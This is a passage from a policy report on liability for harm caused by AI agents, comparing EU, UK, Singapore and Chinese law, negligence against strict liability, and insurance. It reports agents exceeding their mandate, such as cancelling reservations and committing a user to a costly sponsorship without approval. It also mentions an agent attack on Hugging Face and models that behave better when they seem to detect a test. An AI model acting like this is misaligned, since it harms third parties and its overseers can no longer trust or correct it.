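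Another presumption covers technically complex cases. Even if the company discloses everything, nobody may be able to explain why the model cancelled the scan. If it is excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume whichever of these the patient shows is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. How much they help the patient depends on the country, because courts must decide what "likely" and "excessive" mean. In Germany, a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that it is likely would be a considerable advantage.

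A developer can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. After the incidents of 2026, this defence would probably work only for a kind of behaviour that nobody had seen before. The directive also allows member states to remove the defence in some circumstances.

A component maker has another defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. If Anthropic successfully blamed OpenClaw's missing approval step, and OpenClaw was exempt, the patient would have no claim against either of them under the directive.

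#### Which products and which countries?

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it covers no agent yet. Earlier products stay under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the directive. Developers replace their models every few months, so the directive will probably cover most agents in use fairly soon. It does not cover the version of Claude that Bird used, which was released well before December 2026.

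In the summer, member states were well behind schedule in writing the directive into national law (transposition). CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption by a member state around the start of 2026. In June, Jones Day listed Germany, Finland and Lithuania among the countries with published draft bills. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* later described preparations in Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia and France, and found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. At least nine of the 27 member states had therefore not transposed the directive at that point.

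If a country misses the deadline for transposing the directive, EU law generally does not let a patient there rely on it against a private company. The patient would have to use the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. In some cases the patient could sue the state for the loss its delay caused. Even countries that finish on time may have different rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts differed on the scientific-knowledge defence, compensation for non-financial harm and how much evidence companies must disclose.

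### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but does not itself provide compensation for harm. It divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a gym would if it used an agent to manage its classes. People who use AI for personal, non-professional activities are not deployers, so Bird would have had no deployer's duties when he used an agent to book his workouts.

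Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), but the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems used for listed purposes such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit. The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it complies with the act before releasing it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. If Workday's software for screening job applicants fell under the act, Workday would be the provider and each employer using it would be a deployer.

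A general-purpose agent is harder to classify, because the same product might both book a class and reject job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that a company can't avoid the high-risk rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its own materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The Commission's draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*. The high-risk rules might therefore still apply to a company that divides a recruitment decision among several agents.

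None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In most cases, a system on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

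The delay also affects injured people. Until the high-risk rules apply, a victim cannot rely on a breach of them to have a court presume a defect.

### Does an agent with new tools fall between the categories?

A customer can greatly change an agent's abilities after buying it by connecting it to tools the seller never assessed. The AI Act assigns responsibility in many of these cases. A customer becomes the provider, even though it did not build the agent, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of one that was not high-risk so that it becomes so.

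Suppose a shop buys an agent to answer customers' emails, then connects it to a recruitment site and has it reject job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the shop will replace the seller as the provider of that system. Under the July amendments, the seller must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many sellers will presumably specify this, which could leave the shop with a provider's duties and very little of the information it needs to meet them.

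The rules are less clear for an agent that was high-risk from the start. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial only if the provider's original assessment did not foresee or plan for it. The modification must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or change its intended purpose. If the seller of a recruitment agent planned for customers to connect a calendar, the seller remains the provider when they do. A recruiter may well become the provider if it connects a tool for searching applicants' social media accounts and the seller had not planned for this.

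*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that deployers might try to avoid this by adjusting a model with written prompts instead of further training, then arguing that the change was not substantial even if it has the same effect. Someone who adds a tool could argue similarly, because the model's parameters don't change. That argument shouldn't succeed if the tool makes the system unsafe, since the legal test concerns compliance and purpose.

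The claim is strongest when nobody makes a single identifiable change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the modification of agents as a continuous process that the act's definition only partly covers. An agent might find a new tool for itself, or another company might change a tool it already uses. In either case, the customer has not obviously modified anything, and the original provider may not know that anything has changed. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

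So the claim is right about gradual changes but wrong about many deliberate ones. It also doesn't account for agents that are not high-risk before or after they get a new tool. These don't fall between the two categories, because most of the act's duties never applied to anyone involved with them.

The Product Liability Directive leaves a different gap, which concerns agents that people modify for private use. A manufacturer that authorises others to connect a tool to its agent remains liable for damage caused by a defect in that tool, and a company that runs an official store of add-ons could hardly deny having authorised them. A business that substantially modifies an agent without the manufacturer's consent and then sells it becomes a manufacturer too. But someone who makes the same change for private use does not, and the original manufacturer can argue that the defect arose later. The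 victim may then have to prove that the user was careless.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore directs its guidance at organisations that deploy AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four dimensions, which a hospital using an agent to schedule scans might apply as follows.

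1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The hospital could let the agent offer new appointments but give it no means of cancelling existing ones.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. It could name a member of staff who must approve any change that delays an urgent scan.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. It could test the agent on invented patients before launch and monitor it afterwards.
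4. Enable end-user responsibility. It could tell staff what the agent is able to do and train them to recognise its mistakes.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI covers organisations that buy an agent as well as those that build one, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A hospital that bought an agent therefore couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that another company had made it.

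That accountability comes from existing law, so a patient would still need a ground for suing, such as negligence. The framework could help with that claim, because Singapore's courts can consider official guidance when they decide what reasonable care required. A hospital that let its agent cancel urgent scans without human approval would have to justify that. The framework would be less useful against a foreign model developer, because it mainly advises the organisations that deploy agents.

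### Could Britain's self-driving car law work for software?

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from a person to a company, but only after the government has approved the vehicle. To get approval, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must set a safety standard aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each approved vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives and must have the money and ability to do so. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

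While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat, known as the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how it drives. That person still has other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, and must take over after a proper warning. If the vehicle runs a red light, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation.

A different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to work out whether a sensor or the software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

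Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) similarly argues that liability for AI agents should rest with whoever controls them, because that party is best placed to prevent harm. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would remain mostly liable at the two lowest levels, responsibility would begin to move to developers at the next two, and developers would bear more of it at the highest. This division would also give developers a reason to build in approval steps and emergency stops.

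An agent's autonomy often depends on its user. Bird could have required approval for every action or for none. If switching off approvals moved his agent to a higher level, he would become less responsible by supervising it less. The vehicle law avoids this problem because the government decides when a driver may stop watching the road, but nobody has tested OpenClaw and told its users they may stop paying attention.

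Driving is also a single task with a fairly clear standard, while a personal agent may book a class, answer a lawyer's email and buy a sofa on the same day. A car's user can see when the car takes over, but an agent may go from reading a waitlist to changing it without any signal. One authorised company is responsible for the whole vehicle, whereas Bird combined a free program with another company's model and could have switched models, so a regulator would have had no obvious company to authorise.

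The vehicle model would suit some narrower agents better. A bank could offer an agent that only pays household bills, with a model and tools that the bank chose and the customer couldn't change. A regulator could test how often the agent paid the wrong person, authorise the bank to offer it, and make the bank refund mistaken payments. The customer could then reasonably stop checking each payment.

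### The UK's statement on AI harm

Except on vehicles, the most authoritative British account of liability for AI is a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that it is not legally binding, though a judge facing a new question might well find it persuasive.

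The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special liability regime. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation among the available claims. The taskforce's conclusion is close to Herbosch's view that courts can adapt existing law. It reached this conclusion even though its consultation draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and users have limited control over it (CMS's *UKJT consultation*).

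According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version says more about non-delegable duties, which an organisation can't discharge by giving the work to someone else. An English hospital can owe its patients such a duty, so a hospital that lets an agent schedule scans might be liable for the supplier's carelessness as well as its own. The displaced gym customer would gain little, because the usual obstacles to claiming for purely financial loss remain.

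According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive. A patient injured by an AI agent in Belfast may therefore be able to rely on the directive's presumptions, while a patient injured in Liverpool can't.

### China's registration rules and agent guidelines

China had binding rules on registration before it had a policy on agents. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that provide the public in China with AI services that generate text, images, audio or video. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The provider is responsible for the content the service generates. It must also act against users who break the law through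 the service, for example by restricting or suspending their access.

A personal assistant sold to the public would normally fall under these measures because it writes text. But they were designed to regulate content, not actions such as cancelling an appointment, so the patient would have to rely on China's Civil Code. The Code makes people liable for harm they cause through fault and producers liable for harm from defective products. As in California, the patient would need to persuade a court that an agent is a product before using the product rule.

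On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines specifically on agents. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, the National Development and Reform Commission, which is responsible for economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the three bodies want to promote both standardised use and innovation. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the guidelines China's first systematic treatment of agents as a subject for regulation in their own right.

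The guidelines are a policy document that directs government work, and they do not create a claim for damages. Binding rules on agents may follow. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees the guidelines as part of a move from broad principles towards more detailed and operational rules. For now, a company that uses an agent only in its own business may not have to register it under the 2023 measures, even if the agent sends messages to outsiders all day.

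## Should developers pay without fault, and how should the bill be divided?

Most of the laws described so far require an injured person to prove that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Some scholars and campaigners want companies to pay for the harm their agents cause even when neither is true. Economists compared the two approaches decades before AI agents existed, mainly by working out how each would change a company's behaviour before an accident.

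### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a stranger a $2 million loss. For $15,000, the company could add a safeguard, such as having a person approve risky actions, that would cut the chance to 0.2%.

The expected harm, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is $20,000 without the safeguard and $4,000 with it. Spending $15,000 on the safeguard would therefore prevent $16,000 of expected harm. A court that weighed the figures this way would find the company negligent for leaving it out.

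American lawyers call this the Learned Hand test, after the judge in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Under Hand's test, the owner is careless if the burden of adequate precautions is smaller than the probability that the barge will break away multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury. When a precaution only reduces a risk, it makes sense to compare the burden with the reduction, which is $16,000 here.

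A company that can pay its debts would buy the same safeguard under strict liability, because it would face $19,000 in costs with the safeguard and $20,000 without it. The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $4,000 of expected harm. Strict liability puts it on the company, while negligence leaves it with the stranger, because a company that has bought the safeguard owes nothing if the accident happens anyway.

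The liability rule affects how widely the company deploys the agent, as Shavell (1980) explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose one more deployment would earn the company $17,000 before it pays $15,000 for the safeguard. Under negligence, the company would make $2,000 and go ahead. But the deployment would also impose $4,000 of expected harm on strangers, leaving people as a whole $2,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm too, so it would expect to lose $2,000 and wouldn't deploy. In Shavell's own example, if careful taxi drivers don't pay for the accidents that still happen, fares are too low and people take too many rides.

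The effect is strongest when the victims are strangers. Customers who understand a risk can treat it as part of the price and buy less, but the person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist could not do that. Victims can also influence accidents, and Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done gives both sides the right incentives. If developers always paid for break-ins, website owners would have less reason to fix their authorisation checks. Allowing developers to use the victim's carelessness as a defence would solve most of that problem.

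#### When the company cannot pay

A company with $500,000 can lose only $500,000, however large the judgment. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that companies that can't pay full damages take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. In the example, the company's expected payment is $5,000 without the safeguard (1% of $500,000) and $1,000 with it. The safeguard costs $15,000 but saves the company only $4,000, so the company won't buy it.

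| Rule and company | Company's expected cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, company can pay in full | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Strict liability, company can pay in full | $20,000 | $19,000 |
| Negligence, company has $500,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Strict liability, company has $500,000 | $5,000 | $16,000 |

The problem is slightly milder under negligence, because a careful company isn't liable. In this example, a company would buy the safeguard if it had more than $1.5 million under negligence, or more than about $1.9 million under strict liability. A company with $1.6 million would therefore buy it under negligence but not under strict liability, which is supposed to be the tougher rule.

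### The case for paying without fault

One of the broadest proposals appeared on an online forum soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever runs a model should answer for its acts as if they had committed them. Anthropic would answer for Claude even when it runs Claude on Google's hardware. Google would answer for Moonshot's Kimi if it ran that model, and a person who ran a DeepSeek model at home would answer for that copy. The aim is to place the whole cost on the party most able to prevent harm, so that it spends money on safety rather than on paperwork that makes it look blameless.

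Responsibility is simple to assign when one company runs everything, as OpenAI did in its tests, but harder to assign for most agents. In the Melbourne case, Anthropic ran the model, so it would apparently have to answer for the cancelled reservation, even though Andrew Bird had chosen the tools and the task.

The writer would include criminal liability. If a crime required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. One commenter objected that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills when the dog bites someone, but nobody would treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another noted that prosecutors rarely charge an American company over a single act by an ordinary employee, so a company would be treated more harshly for its model than for its staff. A third expected people to set up limited companies just to absorb the penalties. Limiting the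 proposal to civil liability would answer the first two objections but not the third, which is the problem Shavell described.

A better argument for the civil version, also from a comment, is that strict liability removes one reason a company might avoid testing. Under negligence, a company that finds a danger in its own tests and releases the model anyway creates evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to look. Under strict liability it would pay whether or not it knew about the danger, and knowing could only help it avoid the accident. Failing to test can also be negligent, but to decide that, a court has to know what tests a careful company would have run, and developers of agents have no settled practice yet.

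Strict liability also spares the court from estimating the numbers in Hand's formula. Nobody can look up the chance that a new model will attack a stranger's website. The developer can estimate that chance better than a judge can, and strict liability gives the developer a reason to get it right.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would impose no-fault liability only in some settings, depending on what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser doesn't qualify because the remaining risk comes from the market. The adviser can't control a crash, which hurts all its customers at once. A laboratory that tests hacking agents looks like a better candidate because it chooses the test environment and can disconnect it.

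### The case for keeping fault

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he does not expect American judges to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if they consider the technology useful to society. Injured people would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Calo accepts that carelessness is harder to prove while standards of reasonable practice are forming, but thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

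One obstacle to strict liability is that courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Agents that answer email and book restaurants are becoming common. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon. Shavell's reasoning about taxis supports this, since fares that leave out the cost of accidents are too low however many taxis are on the road. But a lawyer suing an AI company today still faces the existing rule.

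Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence on its merits, with some qualifications. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run, have many uses and change quickly, and negligence is flexible enough to adapt. It is also more sensitive to benefits that the company doesn't collect. Suppose the extra deployment in the example would also bring $5,000 of benefits to people who pay nothing for it. The deployment would then be worthwhile, with a total benefit of $22,000 and a total cost of $19,000. Strict liability would still prevent it, because the company would weigh the $19,000 cost against only its own $17,000 benefit.

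This is a good objection where such benefits are large, as they may be in medical research. It is weaker for a shopping agent, because its maker can charge users for most of the value they get from it. The objection also doesn't address fairness. If a deployment benefits thousands of people and injures one, a negligence rule can leave the injured person to bear the loss alone.

Supporters of strict liability often argue that nobody can prove fault inside a neural network. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, replied in Axios, "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability." If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software's data. The same reasoning would work for an agent that breaks into a hospital's network. It works less well when an agent does something that is usually harmless, such as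 cancelling a reservation, because the court must find out whether anyone could have known that the reservation belonged to someone else.

Neither strict liability nor negligence is best for every agent. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes should each govern different uses and harms. Given the arguments above, strict liability makes most sense when an agent can seriously harm strangers and one company controls how it runs. Negligence seems better for general-purpose assistants, especially when the user and the website could also have prevented the harm.

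### Four ways to divide the bill

Under either rule, a court may find several parties responsible. Suppose the $2 million accident involved a model developer with plenty of money and an agent builder with $500,000.

Dividing the bill **by control** means that the party that controlled the harmful step pays. This rule is easy to apply to a laboratory's own tests. It is harder to apply to the Melbourne case, where the model chose the step, OpenClaw's harness carried it out and Bird had set the permissions. The rule also rewards developers for giving up control, because a developer that has released an open-weight model no longer controls what any copy does.

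One way to divide the bill is to charge the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain why the provider is often that party: users may be unable to recognise a defect or change how the agent works. However, if a booking-software company could have added the missing check for $500, it should pay before a developer whose safeguard would have cost $15,000. This rule is limited because the cheapest precaution may become obvious only after the accident, when it is too late to take it.

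**Companies can divide the bill by contract.** Gabison and Xian note that providers are reluctant to accept risks they can't measure, because they can't foresee how customers will use their agents. Under the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain easily will move a risk to whoever can handle it most cheaply, provided the law has first made clear who is liable. This is plausible for a model developer and a bank, but much less so for consumers, who must accept contracts in which software companies disclaim all liability, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes. A contract between two companies can also decide only which of them finally pays, and doesn't take away a third party's right to sue.

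Under joint liability, the victim can collect everything from any one responsible party, which can then seek contributions from the others. California treats medical bills this way. Suppose a court puts 60% of the fault for a $2 million loss on the builder, which has only $500,000, and 40% on the developer. If each owed only its own share, the developer would pay $800,000 and the builder $500,000, leaving the victim $700,000 short. Under joint liability, the victim gets the full $2 million. The developer can recover at most $500,000 from the builder, so it pays at least 75% of the bill for 40% of the fault.

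The barge case raised the same difficulty. Hand divided the damage from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the owner of the tug that had set it adrift and the company that had chartered the tug. The law capped what the tug's owner had to pay, and Hand acknowledged that the charterer might therefore not recover its full contribution.

Joint liability is hard on the richest defendant, but someone has to cover the $700,000 the builder can't pay. The victim had no say in who built the agent, while the developer could refuse to supply builders that have no insurance or no approval step for dangerous actions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that making a second party liable improves care directly only if that party can observe what the first one does. A developer sees the text that reaches its model but may not know which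 actions the builder's software holds for approval, so it would have to ask the builder for proof.

### Sorting harms by how person and agent worked together

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, begins with the relationship between the user and the agent. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together, and distinguishes the following types of interaction.

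- In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product law applies if the tool is defective.
- In collaborative planning, the person and the agent divide the work. The person may set a goal and leave the method to the agent, or the agent may recommend something that the person then does.
- In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

A court would classify the step that caused the harm, not the whole incident, using the agent's log to answer four questions.

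1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool requests connect that goal to the harmful step in an ordinary way?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected a third party?

Yao applies this to a case that The New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

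Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting into a conference, so this was collaborative planning and not drift. The answer to the third question depends on the permissions he had granted. The answer to the fourth is that the agent made a large financial commitment without asking him. Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, specifies the result and leaves the method to the contractor. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods, so responsibility would tend to fall on the companies that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share it if he had knowingly given the agent full discretion over his money.

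The result seems fair, but the comparison with a contractor doesn't fully support it. An agent can't be sued the way a human contractor can, so Yao has to put the developer or deployer in the contractor's place. That is a policy choice, though a reasonable one. A person who hires a contractor carelessly can also be liable, and Gabison and Xian would extend this to people who choose an unsuitable agent or fail to supervise it.

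Yao treats drift like an employee's "frolic", a departure from work so complete that the employer is no longer responsible. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Much would then depend on whether some chain of steps connected the user's request to the harm, which the developer would assert and the user would deny.

The framework is also better at dividing liability between users and companies than among the companies themselves. In the Davos case, Yao writes that the "developer, tool provider, or deployer" may be liable, but gives no rule for choosing among them. Joint liability could fill that gap.

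Yao's proposed standard of care for developers is more immediately useful. A "Reasonable Agent" would describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it, show how certain it is of its advice, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can much more easily find out whether an agent had an approval step than whether it had a 1% chance of causing harm. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may come to approve everything out of habit.

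### Will insurers pay?

Many businesses that use agents have commercial general liability policies, which typically cover claims for injury and property damage. These policies may cover harm from AI simply because they don't exclude it. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard forms for American insurers, now offers three optional forms that let insurers remove that cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reproduces Verisk's description of them.

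| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The January 2026 edition of the forms defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model almost certainly fits, because the model writes every request the agent carries out. If a hospital's policy contained CG 40 47 and its agent cancelled an urgent scan for a patient who then had a heart attack, the hospital would probably have to pay the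 claim itself or rely on other cover.

It is unclear how many insurers use the forms. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover and so benefits from exclusions, predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many had. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption of some kind of AI exclusion but thought competition might lead some insurers to charge more for covering AI instead. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so it could block a claim even when the AI belonged to someone else.

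Insurers are retreating mainly because of a rise in lawsuits of all kinds, not because of agents. McMullin said that most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and what companies tell investors. Businesses that use agents may still lose cover because of this retreat.

#### Policies written for agents

Other insurers have begun to sell the cover that these forms remove. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that its standalone policy would pay up to $25 million per organisation and that it had improved its cover for autonomous agents. Armilla is a coverholder, a firm that can issue policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Lloyd's describes it in *Armilla AI* as the first coverholder dedicated solely to AI liability.

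In February Armilla and the insurer Chaucer introduced a combined product. According to Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, Chaucer's part covers losses from security breaches, while Armilla's covers an agent's actions "where no cyber event has occurred". Both parts seem to be involved when an agent breaks into another company's system. *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the arrangement includes rules for dividing such overlapping losses.

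The new insurers differ in how closely they inspect what they insure. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard and audits in which testers try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously. It also reported that AIUC charges less for safer systems. Testudo promised its customers that it would not require invasive audits. Testudo also said it would not yet cover companies that develop generative AI or customise models for sale, which excludes many of the companies that decide how an agent behaves.

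#### Would compulsory insurance solve the problem?

A government could require anyone who deploys a risky agent to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers. In the invented example, the company with $500,000 would have to buy $2 million of cover. If the insurer charged exactly the expected loss and could check for the safeguard, the premium would be $20,000 without it and $4,000 with it. The company would save $16,000 on its premium by spending $15,000, so it would buy the safeguard it had refused before. The insurer would also pay the victim in full.

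If the insurer couldn't check whether the company had the safeguard, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would have no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could then make the company less careful. Under strict liability, an uninsured company with $1.9 million would find the safeguard barely worth buying, because it would reduce the company's expected payment by $15,200. If the same company were fully insured, it wouldn't have to pay for the harm itself, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. This is why Shavell concluded in 2005 that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

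Insurers can have an auditor confirm that an agent has a spending cap, that it needs approval to cancel anything and that its test environment has no internet connection. The model's own tendencies are harder to price, because some models behave better when they appear to recognise a test and developers replace models every few months. A compulsory insurance scheme would therefore work best if premiums depended mainly on the agent's permissions and containment.

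Shavell also considered requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money. This doesn't weaken the incentive to take care, but it excludes small firms that could do useful work safely. A $2 million requirement would shut out the company with $500,000, although it could afford both the safeguard and a $4,000 premium. Compulsory insurance would let that company operate, though it could still exclude hobbyists, who may value a personal agent highly but earn no money from it to pay a premium.

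Insurance is least able to help with the largest losses. Armilla's $25 million limit is one fortieth of the $1 billion in property damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Most leading agents also run on a few families of models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week. An insurer that had priced each agent separately might be unable to pay them all. A government that made cover compulsory would have to decide how to handle losses above the limit. It could make the model developer liable for the excess, set up a public fund, or use licensing to block the most dangerous agents until someone has checked them.

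## How can an agent's act be traced to a responsible person?

An injured person can't sue anyone or claim on anyone's insurance without knowing whose agent did the damage. In the Melbourne gym case, the booking system received a valid login and a request to cancel a reservation. The system probably couldn't determine whether Andrew Bird or a program had sent the request, which program it was, or whether Bird had allowed the program to cancel anything.

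People often make an agent's acts hard to trace by giving it their own password. Sharing passwords leaves gaps in accountability, as Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo explain in *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Businesses do much the same with API keys, strings of characters that work for whoever holds them and so don't prove who is using them. People often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs. The owner of a password or key can then blame the agent, or a thief, for almost anything done with it. Security engineers want non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that the person behind an act can't credibly deny it.

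### Early proposals and what followed

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early account of how to trace agents, Alan Chan and colleagues assessed three measures: real-time monitoring, logs of what agents do, and identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. Developers could already watermark AI-generated text and images, but an identifier could also cover an agent's use of outside tools and services. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argued that agents will need shared technical systems, much as the web needs HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. These systems would link actions to particular agents and people, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and remedy harm.

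Companies have since built parts of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol sets out how agents connect to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol covers how they communicate with one another. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities inside a business. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid in law.

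### An identifier tied to a person

An identifier that a stranger can trust usually relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. It could work as follows.

1. The agent's owner creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see.
2. A registrar checks who the owner is and signs a certificate linking the public key to that person or company.
3. The agent's harness uses the private key to sign each request.
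4. The platform uses the public key to check the signature, and asks the registrar whether the certificate is still valid.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key sent exactly that request, and that the registrar vouched for the owner. It doesn't show that the owner wanted the request sent. A thief could have copied the key, the registrar could have checked badly, and the owner could be a company with no money.

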